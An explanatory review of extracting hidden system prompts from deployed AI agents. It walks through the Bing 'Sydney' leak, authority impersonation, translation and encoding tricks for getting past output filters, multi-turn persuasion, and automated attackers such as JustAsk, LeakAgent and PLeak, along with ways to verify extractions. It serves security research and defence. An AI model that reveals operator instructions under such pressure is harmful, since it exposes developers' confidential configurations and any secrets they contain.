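# Extracting system prompts from deployed chat and voice agents: methods, evidence and reporting

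## System prompts, deployed agents and what counts as extraction

A company can build a chat or voice assistant on an existing language model, the base model, by writing instructions that the model receives before the customer's first word. These instructions, called the system prompt, give the model a role, rules and a list of tools, and the customer normally does not see them. The base model, system prompt, tools and any filters together make up a deployed agent once the product is in public use. System prompt extraction means recovering all or part of the system prompt from the agent's replies.

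The best-known early case is Bing Chat, a search assistant that Microsoft announced on 7 February 2023. The next day a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got the model to ignore its instructions and write out the text at the start of its input (Ars Technica, *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack*, 2023). The reply was a list of rules for an assistant codenamed "Sydney", including a rule against disclosing the codename. Willison (2023) quotes another line on his blog, which instructed the model to decline requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent". The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned that the model might have made the text up. A day after Liu, another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same list by posing as a developer at OpenAI. Liu's first prompt soon stopped working, but he found another approach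 that worked. On 14 February Microsoft confirmed that the text was genuine.

Public collections of leaked prompts followed. OWASP, a software-security organisation, links to several of the early ones in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in its list of risks. More recently, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) described GitHub repositories, with over 137,000 stars, that hold the prompts of Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products. Stars are users' bookmarks, so they measure interest, not accuracy. The Sydney text was supported by an independent second extraction and confirmed by its owner, but an entry in these collections may have neither form of support.

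### What a system prompt contains and how it reaches the model

Much of a typical prompt consists of routine instructions. Sydney's prompt covered the assistant's name, the tone of its answers and the requests it should turn down, such as jokes that could hurt a group of people. Prompts for agents with tools also describe each tool. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an email assistant whose prompt lists functions for reading, sending and forwarding messages. OWASP describes a banking chatbot whose prompt states the daily transaction limit, and warns that some developers also leave passwords or database credentials in the text. Prompts can be long. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recovered 6,973 tokens (words or pieces of words) of instructions from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

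The application builds the model's input from several sources. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) lists them as the system instructions, the conversation so far, the user's messages, any documents the application has retrieved and the output of tools. Each message has a role label that identifies its source. Software then turns the messages into one sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking the boundaries between different kinds of message. The model generates its reply by continuing that sequence.

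The labels can differ between vendors. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) reserves "system" messages for text that OpenAI adds and gives the application builder a separate "developer" role. The general term "system prompt" covers both. A developer may not know that a system message exists, so text recovered from a deployed agent could contain instructions that the company running the agent did not write.

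The single sequence makes extraction possible. The model has to process the system prompt to follow it, and it can reproduce any text it processes, just as it can repeat a sentence the user typed earlier. Serpa and colleagues describe the role labels as "conventions, not architectural separation", so the model has to learn from training which parts of the sequence carry authority.

### The instruction hierarchy

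The instruction hierarchy is a model's trained tendency to rank developer instructions above user requests, and both above text that arrives through tools. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it because models often gave a developer's prompt the same priority as a message from an untrusted stranger. They compared this to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges.

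They addressed this with training data that separated lower-ranking instructions that fit the developer's purpose from those that oppose it or are unrelated to it. For example, a car dealer's bot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but should not sell a car for a dollar. For extraction, they paired explicit requests for the system prompt with refusals, and basic questions, such as whether the assistant has a browser, with helpful answers. After they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, its defence against extraction improved by 63%, but it also refused some harmless requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now an old model, so the figure is mainly useful as evidence that training can change this behaviour at all.

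To produce the refusals, Wallace and colleagues prompted a model to act as if it could not see the system message. When asked what the first message of the chat contained, the model would answer that the user's own question was the first. Such a denial in a transcript can therefore be trained behaviour, so it is not evidence that there is no hidden prompt. OpenAI has since asked its models to refuse without confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist, and to lie only as a last resort.

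Models learn the instruction hierarchy, and no separate permission check enforces it. In conventional software, such a check runs outside the text of the request, so a user without the right permission cannot open a file however well they phrase the question. Part of the hierarchy does not come from deliberate training. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that in ordinary training conversations the text after a system prompt almost always obeys that prompt, and the model learns this association. Such associations can fail under unfamiliar wording. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can internally give more weight to the user's request than to the privileged instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Model Spec is a target for behaviour and that training can never cover every situation.

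The broadest test so far had similar results. Serpa and colleagues tested 363 models from one online catalogue, using a system prompt that contained a random 16-character code and told the model to protect it. An AI agent directed by a researcher then tried to talk each model into printing the code, and succeeded with 296 of them. Each success shows that the model followed a user's request over a developer's instruction at least once, but not how often it would do so. The models that kept the code might still reveal it in response to techniques the agent didn't try.

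### Extraction and the attacks around it

Suppose a furniture shop runs a chat agent with this system prompt: "You handle returns for a furniture shop. Offer store credit before you offer a refund. Pass complaints about broken chairs to a member of staff." A customer who gets the agent to print those sentences has extracted the prompt. If the customer instead talks the agent into promising a full refund and a free sofa, they have overridden its task, which researchers call goal hijacking, but they may not have seen any of the prompt. Serpa and colleagues recall a similar case from 2023, when the sales bot at a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville accepted an offer of one dollar for a new Tahoe.

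Jailbreaking aims instead to get past the safety behaviour that training gave the base model, for example to obtain a phishing email. Wallace and colleagues note that a jailbreak often does not conflict with anything in the system prompt. The furniture shop's prompt does not mention phishing, and a customer who got the agent to write such an email would learn nothing about store credit.

In the attacks above, the person typing is the attacker. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes instructions into a web page, email or document for an agent to read, so the user may be the victim. In *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, Willison relayed a demonstration in which text planted on a website made Bing Chat try to draw personal information out of the visitor. Liu's extraction targeted the same product, but a fix for one attack would not necessarily have stopped the other.

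Researchers disagree on how prompt injection, jailbreaking and extraction relate. Serpa and colleagues use "prompt injection" as the broad term, with goal hijacking and prompt leakage as two possible results and jailbreaking as a subset. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* treats injection, jailbreaking and extraction as separate objectives. It adds that success at one does not establish success at another, although a jailbreak technique can help with extraction. The second usage is safer for interpreting results, because readers cannot infer an extraction rate from a published "injection" rate without knowing what the study counted as a success.

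Prompts also leak without any conversation with the model. In July 2026 a security advisory, OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User [Non-Admin]* (2026), described a flaw in Open WebUI, a web application for chatting with language models. When an ordinary user logged in, the application sent a routine web request, and the response contained the system prompts that the administrator had set. This software flaw disclosed system prompts, but it is not evidence of how the model would respond to probing.

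### Four outcomes that reports merge

"The agent leaked its system prompt" can describe very different results. The furniture shop's prompt is short enough to show them side by side.

| Outcome | What the tester holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | The whole prompt, word for word | All three sentences as the shop wrote them |
| Faithful paraphrase | Every instruction, in other words | "I deal with furniture returns, suggest credit ahead of refunds and send broken chairs to staff" |
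| Fragment | Part of the prompt, with the rest missing | "Offer store credit before you offer a refund" |
| Description of capabilities | What the agent can do for a user | "I can help you return an item" |

Published studies count different rows of this table as successful extraction. Serpa and colleagues count the recovery of a fragment, a 16-character code that must match exactly, so they exclude partial, encoded or paraphrased leaks. Zheng and colleagues measure how closely the recovered text matches the meaning of the whole prompt. The text they recovered for one of Claude Code's subordinate agents differed in wording from the text others had obtained by decompiling the software package, but it scored 0.94 for similarity of meaning. Both papers report high success, but their headline numbers are not directly comparable.

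A strict exact-match test can also miss real leaks. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), which examined leaks of private data from AI agents and not system prompts in particular, found 12 samples that revealed useful content without repeating any protected item word for word. Another 88 contained the exact item, so counting only exact matches would have missed 12 of the 100 leaks.

It is hardest to distinguish a fragment of a system prompt from a description of capabilities. OpenAI compares a system prompt to a customer-service worker's training manual, which the worker uses to answer questions without handing it over. Its models may normally tell a user their identity, tools and knowledge cutoff, but they should not give out the text of the prompt or a paraphrase from which someone could reconstruct it. In OpenAI's example, a shop's prompt forbids the assistant to grant refunds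 and tells it to sound empathetic when it declines. The developer has marked the first rule as shareable and the second as private. An assistant that tells a customer it cannot authorise refunds is behaving correctly, even though it has restated a line of its prompt. A tester cannot see how the developer marked that line, so cannot tell from the reply alone whether anything has leaked.

Inference also makes extraction harder to define. OWASP expects that attackers can work out many of an agent's restrictions by using it and watching what it does, without obtaining the wording. After twenty conversations about returns, a customer could write down the store-credit rule quite accurately from the agent's behaviour, without recovering any of the hidden text.

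### The tester's position

A tester can examine a deployed agent only through conversation. In the setting Zheng and colleagues study, the tester sends text and reads the replies, without access to the model's weights or internal states and without prior knowledge of the prompt, the base model's architecture or the defences. Rate limits and cost restrict the number of queries. With a voice agent, the conversation also passes through speech recognition and speech synthesis.

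Outside testers also cannot see the company's logs, so even a plain refusal is hard to interpret. It could come from the model or from a filter around it. When Liu's first wording stopped working on Bing Chat, he told Ars Technica that he would be surprised if Microsoft had done more than slightly adjust a content filter, but he could only guess.

Laboratory testers can check an extraction more easily than testers of deployed agents. Serpa and colleagues wrote the system prompt themselves, so they had the ground truth, the actual text to check a reply against. Their code was a random string planted as a secret, so they could detect a leak by exact match. The probing agent never saw the code, but after each reply their software showed it whether the code had come out, a signal that a deployed agent doesn't provide.

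Results from either setting depend on how the tester counts targets and attempts. The target is the one agent or model under test. Serpa and colleagues removed 19 catalogue entries that were only second names for models already on the list, because keeping them would have counted some successes twice. An attempt is one conversation in which the tester tries to extract the prompt, however many turns it takes. The attempt budget is the number of attempts the tester allows for each target. Zheng and colleagues set it at 20 per model. Serpa and colleagues did not give every model the same budget, because they stopped testing a model once it revealed the code and tried further techniques on the rest.

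Suppose a tester picks ten shops' chat agents and makes five attempts on each. An attempt counts as one whether it ends in a refusal after a single message or runs to six turns. Four of the 50 attempts reveal part of a system prompt, two from the same agent and one each from two others. The attack success rate is successes divided by trials, so it is 8% (4/50) if each attempt is a trial and 30% (3/10) if each target agent is a trial.

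## How probing brings a hidden prompt out

A tester can ask the furniture shop's agent for its prompt outright, ask for an altered version, give it a reason to share the prompt, or work towards the prompt over several turns. A program can also choose or write the messages. These techniques differ in how they get past the training and instructions that favour refusal.

### Why refusals fail

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations for why refusal training fails: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Researchers studying extraction have since used both.

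Competing objectives arise because developers train a model for several goals. The model learns to continue text plausibly in pretraining, to follow instructions in later training, and to refuse some instructions in safety training. A message can make these goals conflict. Wei and colleagues told models to open their answers with a cheerful phrase of acceptance. Models tend to follow that instruction because it is harmless, and a refusal rarely follows such an opening in ordinary text. GPT-4 then answered 22% of 32 harmful requests, compared with 6% when the required opening was a plain greeting. The difference is only about five requests, but it is consistent with this explanation.

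In extraction, helpfulness conflicts with confidentiality. The furniture shop's agent should answer questions about its service and follow reasonable requests about the form of its answers, but it may also have to keep its instructions private. Both duties apply when someone asks how it decides on refunds.

Mismatched generalisation means that refusal training covers fewer forms of request than the model can handle. Pretraining draws on a huge range of text, including many languages, data formats and codes, while refusal training uses a much smaller set of examples. Wei and colleagues sent harmful requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and asked for replies in the same code. GPT-4 answered 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to interpret the requests, so in this case GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable.

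The same gap could exist for system prompts. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to refuse explicit requests for the prompt, but a model trained this way might still comply with a request that never mentions a prompt.

Training against one technique may also fail to protect against others. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in Wei and colleagues' test, but each of the 32 requests succeeded with at least one of 28 techniques. With GPT-4, a combination of several techniques succeeded on 94% of the requests, although none of its parts exceeded 50% alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) suggests that combinations work better because a combined message is further from the examples in safety training than a message using only one of the techniques.

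Both explanations are still hypotheses. Wei and colleagues tested harmful requests, not prompt extraction, on models now three years old, and they could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained those models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them together "a prominent hypothesis" and says researchers do not yet understand the specific reasons well enough.

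Extraction is also stricter than jailbreaking in one respect. Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) point out in *PLeak* that a jailbreak only needs an answer with the forbidden kind of content, while a verbatim extraction has to match the hidden text word for word. When they adapted two automated jailbreaking methods to extraction, most exact-match rates were low.

### Direct requests and requests to transform the text

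A direct request asks for the system prompt, or asks the agent to describe the instructions it follows. It can work because many developers never tell the model to keep its prompt confidential, and models normally follow the user's instructions. Zheng and colleagues report that a single question about the model's own guidelines worked on 33 of their 41 models. But because such a question invites a description, the reply may summarise trained behaviour rather than reproduce any prompt text.

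*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* separates these explicit attempts from implicit ones, which present the disclosure as another task. A tester might ask the agent to translate the preceding text, paraphrase it, convert it to a data format, encode it, or repeat or complete a passage. Because agents do this kind of work all the time, the model may treat the message as a language exercise and not recognise that the result discloses its instructions.

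Transformation can also defeat a filter on the agent's output. Suppose the furniture shop blocks any reply that contains a sentence from its prompt. A French translation of all three sentences would pass, because the filter looks for the English wording. Hui and colleagues' method has the target change its reply in a known way, for example by reversing the word order, and then undoes the change to recover the original.

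These methods make the recovered copy less certain. Translating the French text back into English gives a paraphrase, so the exact wording remains unknown. Models also make mistakes when they write in codes, which is one reason Wei and colleagues labelled their results by hand. When the tester supplies the beginning of a passage and asks the model to complete it, the model may continue with plausible text that appears nowhere in its prompt.

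### Authority, persuasion and gradual approaches

Von Hagen's claim to be an OpenAI developer is an example of claimed authority. Other testers say they are auditors or safety researchers. A model cannot check such a claim from the conversation. The role label still marks the message as the user's, but the content describes someone who would have a right to see the prompt, so a refusal looks unhelpful.

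Zheng and colleagues list other forms of persuasion, including urgency, flattery, offering to exchange information and claiming that other assistants share their instructions, and attribute them all to competing objectives. In one of their transcripts, however, Claude Opus 4.5 identified an appeal to compliance rules as manipulation and gave only part of what the tester wanted. Persuasion can also change what a model says. Microsoft's Phi-4 claimed to be an OpenAI model after an appeal to authority, but correctly named Microsoft under several other techniques.

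It is hard to tell which explanation accounts for a given success. Zheng and colleagues classify role-play as mismatched generalisation, while Wei and colleagues explain popular role-play jailbreaks by competing objectives. The categories overlap in practice too, because a tester who plays a developer also claims a developer's authority. Even when a transcript shows that a technique worked on an agent, it cannot show which weakness in training was responsible.

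Gradual approaches spread the request over several turns. The tester might begin with questions that any agent should answer, such as which topics it covers, then ask about its limits, and only later ask for the wording of its rules. The tester can also start with a large request, expecting a refusal, and then ask for a small part. Another approach is to state something false about the prompt so that the agent corrects it and reveals a detail.

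This works partly because the model's earlier replies become part of its input. Once the furniture shop's agent has described its policy on store credit, a request for the exact wording looks like a follow-up to information it has already shared, and a refusal would break the pattern of the conversation. Models tend to stay consistent with what is already in the conversation, so the program in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) feeds each recovered piece of a prompt into the next request.

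*Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which several rounds of conversation raised the average attack success rate from 17.7% to 86.2%. The survey names sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user, as a factor. Each extra round also gives the attack another chance to succeed, so the increase does not measure persuasion alone.

Gradual approaches are difficult to detect because each message may look harmless by itself. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* describes a classifier that gives each message a risk score between 0 and 1. The classifier catches naive attempts in a single turn but has limitations against a tester who adapts over several turns.

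### Automated search with a fixed set of skills

A person who probes an agent has to decide what to try after each refusal. JustAsk, an adaptive tester built by Zheng and colleagues, uses an AI agent to make that decision. JustAsk has 28 techniques, called skills. Fourteen take a single turn, such as a formatting request or an appeal to authority. The other 14 are patterns for arranging single-turn skills over a longer conversation. A ten-turn conversation that uses one pattern and one single-turn skill per turn has about four trillion possible sequences, too many to try in order.

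The search runs in a loop:

1. The program calculates a score for every skill and selects the highest.
2. The agent considers what it knows about the target and writes messages that apply the skill.
3. It holds the conversation, over one turn or several.
4. The program compares the recovered text with text from other attempts and records a success or a failure.
5. It updates the record for that skill and recalculates the scores, up to a budget of 20 attempts.

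The scoring rule comes from the "bandit" problem in statistics, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In this problem, a gambler faces several machines with unknown odds. The gambler wants to play the machine that has paid best so far, but another machine may be better and has had too few plays to show it. The rule, called upper confidence bound or UCB, gives each skill *s* the score

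UCB(s) = mean success + c√(ln N / n_s)

Here N is the total number of attempts so far, n_s is the number that used skill *s*, and c sets the weight of the second term. The mean favours skills that have worked. The second term adds a bonus for uncertainty, and this bonus shrinks the more a skill is tried.

Suppose c = √2, the value Zheng and colleagues used, and the program has made ten attempts. An authority skill has succeeded in four of eight tries, so its score is 0.5 + √2 × √(ln 10 / 8) = 1.26. A translation skill has failed in both of its tries, so its score is 0 + √2 × √(ln 10 / 2) = 1.52. The program tries translation next, because two failures are weak evidence that it never works. If translation fails again, its score drops to 1.26, the authority skill's score rises to 1.27, and the program goes back to authority.

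The published algorithm leaves some of this process unclear. It starts every count at zero, which makes the bonus undefined because n_s is in the denominator. Bandit algorithms usually avoid this by trying each option once, but a tester with 28 skills and 20 attempts would run out of attempts before repeating any skill. The algorithm also stops at the first success, so on a single target every mean would stay at zero until the search ended, and the rule would pick whichever skill had the fewest tries. A record of four successes in eight tries can build up only if the program keeps its counts from earlier targets or continues after a success. In Zheng and colleagues' log for Phi-4, the agent recorded a success on the second attempt and continued to a tenth.

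Some evidence suggests that the selection rule helps. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4, five attempts using the rule came as close to the hidden prompt as ten using random selection. With only three attempts, a plain request without any skills did better than either. Zheng and colleagues call the system "self-evolving", but the rule has a limited role in it. People wrote the list of skills, the program learns which ones to use, and the agent's own language ability determines how well it turns a skill into a message.

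### Trained attackers and optimised queries

*LeakAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely, to train a language model to write extraction queries. The attacking model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, writes a query of 15 to 64 tokens. The program sends the query to a target whose system prompt is known and scores the reply by its similarity to that prompt. It then updates the attacking model using the scores and repeats the cycle.

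Nie and colleagues gave partial credit for each reply, based mainly on how few word changes would turn it into the hidden prompt. If only an exact copy earned a reward, almost every early query would score zero and the attacker would have nothing to learn from. They also gave a bonus to queries that differed from earlier successful ones, so that the attacker would not settle on a single phrasing.

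The method needs the hidden text during training, but not the target's weights. Nie and colleagues had that text because they set the system prompts themselves, using 88 for training and another 58 for testing. An outside tester cannot calculate the score for a deployed agent, so they would have to train the attacker on models they control and hope that its queries also work on the deployed agent.

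Hui and colleagues' PLeak also prepares its queries in advance, but finds them by direct calculation. The tester needs a substitute model whose weights they hold, and a set of example system prompts, 16 in the published experiments. For each candidate query *q*, the program measures how likely the substitute model is to answer by repeating the first *t* tokens of each example prompt:

L(q, t) = −Σ (1/t) log [Pr(e₁ | p, q) × Pr(e₂ | p, q, e₁) × … × Pr(e_t | p, q, e₁, …, e_{t−1})]

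Here *p* is an example prompt, e₁ to e_t are its first *t* tokens, and the sum runs over all the examples. A lower L means the model is more likely to copy the prompts exactly.

The program improves the query one token at a time. It uses a gradient to estimate how each possible replacement would change L, and shortlists the most promising tokens. It then calculates the true value of L for each of these, keeps the best one and moves to the next position, until no replacement helps. The program first targets the opening 30 or 50 tokens of the prompts, then extends the target by the same number of tokens at a time, up to the full length. Hui and colleagues begin with the opening because a model that has produced the first words of a text tends to continue it.

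The finished queries are 8 to 16 tokens long and don't have to form sentences. The tester sends several of them to the real target, compares the replies, and takes the longest passage that two replies share as the reconstructed prompt.

Nie and colleagues describe PLeak as a white-box attack, which needs a model's internals, and therefore call it impractical in many settings. Hui and colleagues call it closed-box. The two groups have different models in mind. Calculating the query requires the substitute model's weights, but attacking the target requires only text. A tester cannot know in advance whether a query tuned to one model will work on another.

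### Inferring the prompt from ordinary replies

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) defines prompt leaking as adversarial interaction that makes an application reveal its hidden prompt. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024), Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov present output2prompt, a method that falls outside this definition because it doesn't involve asking for the prompt. The program collects ordinary replies and uses a separate model to infer which instructions could have produced them.

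To create training data for that model, Zhang and colleagues gathered the names and descriptions of 26,000 custom versions of ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5 write a system prompt for each. They then asked each simulated assistant to describe itself, suggest questions and uses, and compare itself with ChatGPT. They used 25,000 of these examples to train the model, which has 222 million parameters, to predict the prompt from the replies. For a new target, the tester asks the same ordinary questions and gives the answers to the trained model, which estimates the prompt.

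An earlier method used logits, the numbers from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token. Many services do not reveal logits. Even when they do, Zhang and colleagues say that recovering one prompt can take hundreds of thousands of queries.

Inferring a prompt from replies involves no extraction request for a filter to detect, and it can work on an agent that accepts only a fixed list of questions. Zhang and colleagues consider adversarial queries brittle by comparison, because whether these queries work depends on the target's training and on any filters around it.

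This method can only recover instructions that affect the replies the tester collects. General questions to the furniture shop's agent might never bring up broken chairs, so the estimate would omit the rule about passing those complaints to staff. The trained model could also fill the gap with a rule that is common in other prompts. In a test on ordinary user prompts for Llama 2 Chat, the estimates scored 96.7 out of 100 for similarity of meaning, but only 21% matched the original exactly. Testers should call the result an inferred prompt, because the agent never printed it.

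### Access, queries and more complex agents

All four automated methods require access to the target's text replies. They differ in what else the tester needs and in how many queries each target receives.

| Method | What the tester needs besides replies | Queries to a new target |
|---|---|---|
| Skill selection (Zheng and colleagues) | A list of skills and an agent that writes the messages | Up to 20 attempts, each of one or more turns |
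| Trained attacker (Nie and colleagues) | A model to train and targets with known system prompts | 50 in the published test: five queries, ten times each |
| Optimised queries (Hui and colleagues) | The weights of a substitute model and about two hours on one high-end graphics processor | Four in the test on live applications |
| Inference from replies (Zhang and colleagues) | 25,000 example prompts with replies and about four hours on one graphics processor | Four ordinary questions, which return 64 short passages |

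A method with a low number in the last column can still require a lot of preparation. Nie and colleagues' attacker sends a query for every candidate during training, and output2prompt needs replies from thousands of simulated assistants before it can examine a real one. The same preparation can serve many targets, so it adds less work per agent in a large survey than in a test of one agent.

The prompts in these experiments were also short. Those in the live applications that Hui and colleagues tested averaged about 97 tokens, and output2prompt's model for system prompts handles at most 256. Li and colleagues collected prompts from commercial services that run to more than 4,000 tokens and describe tools, logic and safety rules. They tried an existing attack on 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, and it worked steadily less well as the prompts grew longer and more structured. Results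 were also worse when they hid the model's reasoning and tool calls and showed only the final answer, as many deployed agents do.

Li and colleagues responded by dividing the task. Their program starts from a template of the parts a system prompt usually contains and recovers one part at a time. After each reply, it compares the text with the template and rewrites the next query to fill the gaps. It stops or restarts when new replies add little information. Li and colleagues also counted an attack as a failure if the service detected it and refused. This condition is harder than the one JustAsk faces, because JustAsk can respond to a refusal by choosing another skill.

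## How to tell whether an extracted prompt is real

When the furniture shop's agent prints three sentences of instructions, the tester still has to check whether they are in its system prompt. A language model can invent convincing instructions for a furniture shop, because it generates text that plausibly fits the request, and its training data may include public collections of leaked prompts.

An extracted prompt can mix genuine and invented text. The agent might copy two sentences from its prompt and add a third that sounds right, such as a 30-day limit on returns. A model can also reproduce a real prompt from another product. JustAsk's *Your system prompt was never a secret* (2026), the website where Zheng and colleagues publish their extractions, reports that Qwen-2.5 sometimes opened its answers with a preamble known from GPT-4 and then corrected itself.

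### Finding a text to compare with

Few companies publish their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) credited Anthropic and xAI with publishing prompts for their chat products, and found none published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta for their leading systems.

Even a published prompt may differ from the one in use. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Willison noticed that the public text left out the descriptions of several tools. A tester who extracted those descriptions from Claude's chat app and compared them with the published version might wrongly conclude that the model had made them up.

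xAI had a different problem. After its chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, the company blamed a passage in the system prompt, but Willison could not find that passage anywhere in the history of its published prompts. He attributed the gap to xAI's practice of updating the public copy by hand.

A tester can also check an extraction against the program files if the software runs on the user's own computer. Anthropic distributes Claude Code as a package, and a team called Piebald has taken its prompts from those files. According to SourcePulse's *claude-code-system-prompts*, a summary of that project, Piebald has tracked the prompts through 52 versions, so a tester has to compare an extraction with the version it came from. The furniture shop's prompt is on a server, so an outside tester has neither a published copy nor a package to open.

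### Scoring methods

Researchers score extractions in six main ways. The first three in the table require the true text, and planting a secret requires control of the prompt. A judge can work with or without the true text, while checking for agreement requires only the agent's replies.

| Method | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the recovered text is identical to the true one | It rejects a faithful paraphrase |
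| Word overlap | How many words or phrases the two texts share | It rewards stock phrases and can overlook a "not" |
| Embedding similarity | How close the texts are in meaning, as a model represents it | It can give high scores to different texts on one subject |
| Human or model judge | Whether a reader considers the reply a leak | The judge may accept an invention or overlook a real leak |
| Planted secret | Whether a random string appears in the reply | It misses leaks of everything except the string |
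| Agreement | Whether several extractions resemble each other | An invention that the model repeats will pass |

An exact match on a long or unusual text is strong evidence, but one changed comma breaks it, and a transcription error can do the same with a voice agent. Word overlap tolerates small differences, but it can score a false version higher than a faithful one. For example, the shop's second sentence is "Offer store credit before you offer a refund". The false version "Never offer store credit before you offer a refund" keeps all eight words, while the faithful paraphrase "suggest credit ahead of refunds" keeps only "credit".

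Li and colleagues give a similar example with four standard measures. Their target text told an agent to access a user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. One candidate told the agent to refuse all three tasks, and the other reworded and reformatted the original. On ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, the reversed instruction scored 84 out of 100 and the faithful one 27. The reversed instruction also scored higher on BERTScore, by 97 to 87, although BERTScore compares words by meaning and should recognise synonyms.

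Li and colleagues therefore give more weight to the similarity of whole sentences, and check separately for keywords that carry the prompt's structure, such as roles, operations and constraints. They also test how the recovered prompt functions by giving it to a model and comparing the model's answers with those of the original service. An outside tester could try this too, but would need a model similar to the one behind the service. A prompt can also reproduce the right behaviour with the wrong text, as the inferred prompts in the previous section do.

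Embedding similarity compares whole passages. A model converts each text into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions. For texts A and B with embeddings e_A and e_B, the usual score is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(A, B) = (e_A · e_B) / (‖e_A‖ ‖e_B‖)

A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. No fixed score marks a leak, because two unrelated shop prompts may score well above zero. To interpret a score of 0.8, a tester needs to know what a wrong but plausible prompt would score.

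Planting a secret in the prompt avoids this difficulty, because a model is very unlikely to guess a random code. However, someone testing a deployed agent from outside cannot plant one.

The remaining test is agreement between extractions, which some public collections also use to check their entries. LeakHub, a site for leaked prompts, marks a submission as verified once two users have confirmed it. Zhang and Ippolito developed a way to estimate confidence from agreement between extractions. JustAsk makes the largest claim based on agreement.

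### The JustAsk results

Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk against 41 commercial models, with up to 20 attempts per model. They used OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection. Twelve models had closed weights, 23 had open weights, and six were versions that hobbyists or small groups had fine-tuned.

Zheng and colleagues scored the results by agreement, using embedding similarity. Their consistency score is the average of two similarities, one between texts that the same skill produced on different attempts and one between texts from different skills. They counted a model as successfully extracted if it scored at least 0.7. All 41 models did, so they report a success rate of 100%.

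The rate depends heavily on the threshold. It falls to 90.2% (37 models) at 0.75, 73.2% (30) at 0.80 and 46.3% (19) at 0.85. Zheng and colleagues say they chose 0.7 after looking at the scores of successful and failed attempts, but they needed the score because they had no independent way to tell a success from a failure for most targets.

They also sorted the recovered texts by quality. Of the texts from the 41 models, they rated one (2%), from Grok, as verbatim, 12 (29%) as detailed descriptions with specific rules, and 28 (68%) as weak descriptions that gave a basic identity and general guidelines. So for about two-thirds of the models, "successful extraction" means something like a statement that the assistant is helpful, honest and unwilling to cause harm.

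The strongest results came from Claude Code, which is not among the 41. The 6,973 tokens that JustAsk recovered there belong to five prompts, one for the main agent and four for subordinate agents with narrower jobs. The 0.94 similarity score is for just one of these prompts, that of the Explore agent, which searches files. JustAsk's text and Piebald's both forbid this agent to create, modify or delete files.

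A further experiment tested five deployed assistants, with 15 attempts each. Two of them, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, are open-source programming tools, so the true prompt was available in their code. The text JustAsk extracted had a similarity to the real prompt of 0.87 for Gemini CLI and 0.67 for Codex CLI. A fixed set of queries from an older benchmark, Raccoon, scored higher on Gemini CLI, at 0.92. The paper also lists scores of 0.62 to 0.68 for three closed products (Cursor's agent, Perplexity Sonar and Copilot CLI). Those scores are hard to interpret because the paper identifies a source for the true prompt only for the two open-source tools.

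### Whether agreement implies truth

Similar descriptions from different extraction approaches are not good evidence that a prompt is real. A language model's inventions come from the same training each time, so they can be as consistent as copies of a real prompt. Zheng and colleagues argue that such agreement means the content is probably real, but this would be a good argument only if inventions varied from one attempt to the next.

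In the paper's worked example, two skills produced texts that each described a helpful, safe and honest assistant from "Company Y" that declines harmful requests. The texts had a similarity of 0.891, which Zheng and colleagues treat as a confident success. But developers train most assistants to behave this way, so a model with no system prompt could describe itself in the same terms twice.

A high score is strong evidence of a hidden prompt only if models without one rarely reach it. Suppose a tester examines 100 models, half of which have a hidden prompt. Forty-five of the 50 with a prompt pass by giving consistent answers, and so do 40 of the 50 without one. Of the 85 models that pass, 45 have a prompt, or 53%, which is barely higher than the 50% among all the models tested. If only five of the models without a prompt had passed, 90% of the passing models would have one.

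The results on identity show that consistent answers can be false. Eleven of the 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never gave the right one, whichever skill JustAsk used. Baidu's ERNIE named a company called "OpenCore AI", yet its consistency score of 0.746 counted as a success. Zheng and colleagues attribute these errors to training data that contained the output of other companies' models, although a hidden prompt could in principle contain a false identity. If they are right, that part of the "extracted prompt" came from training.

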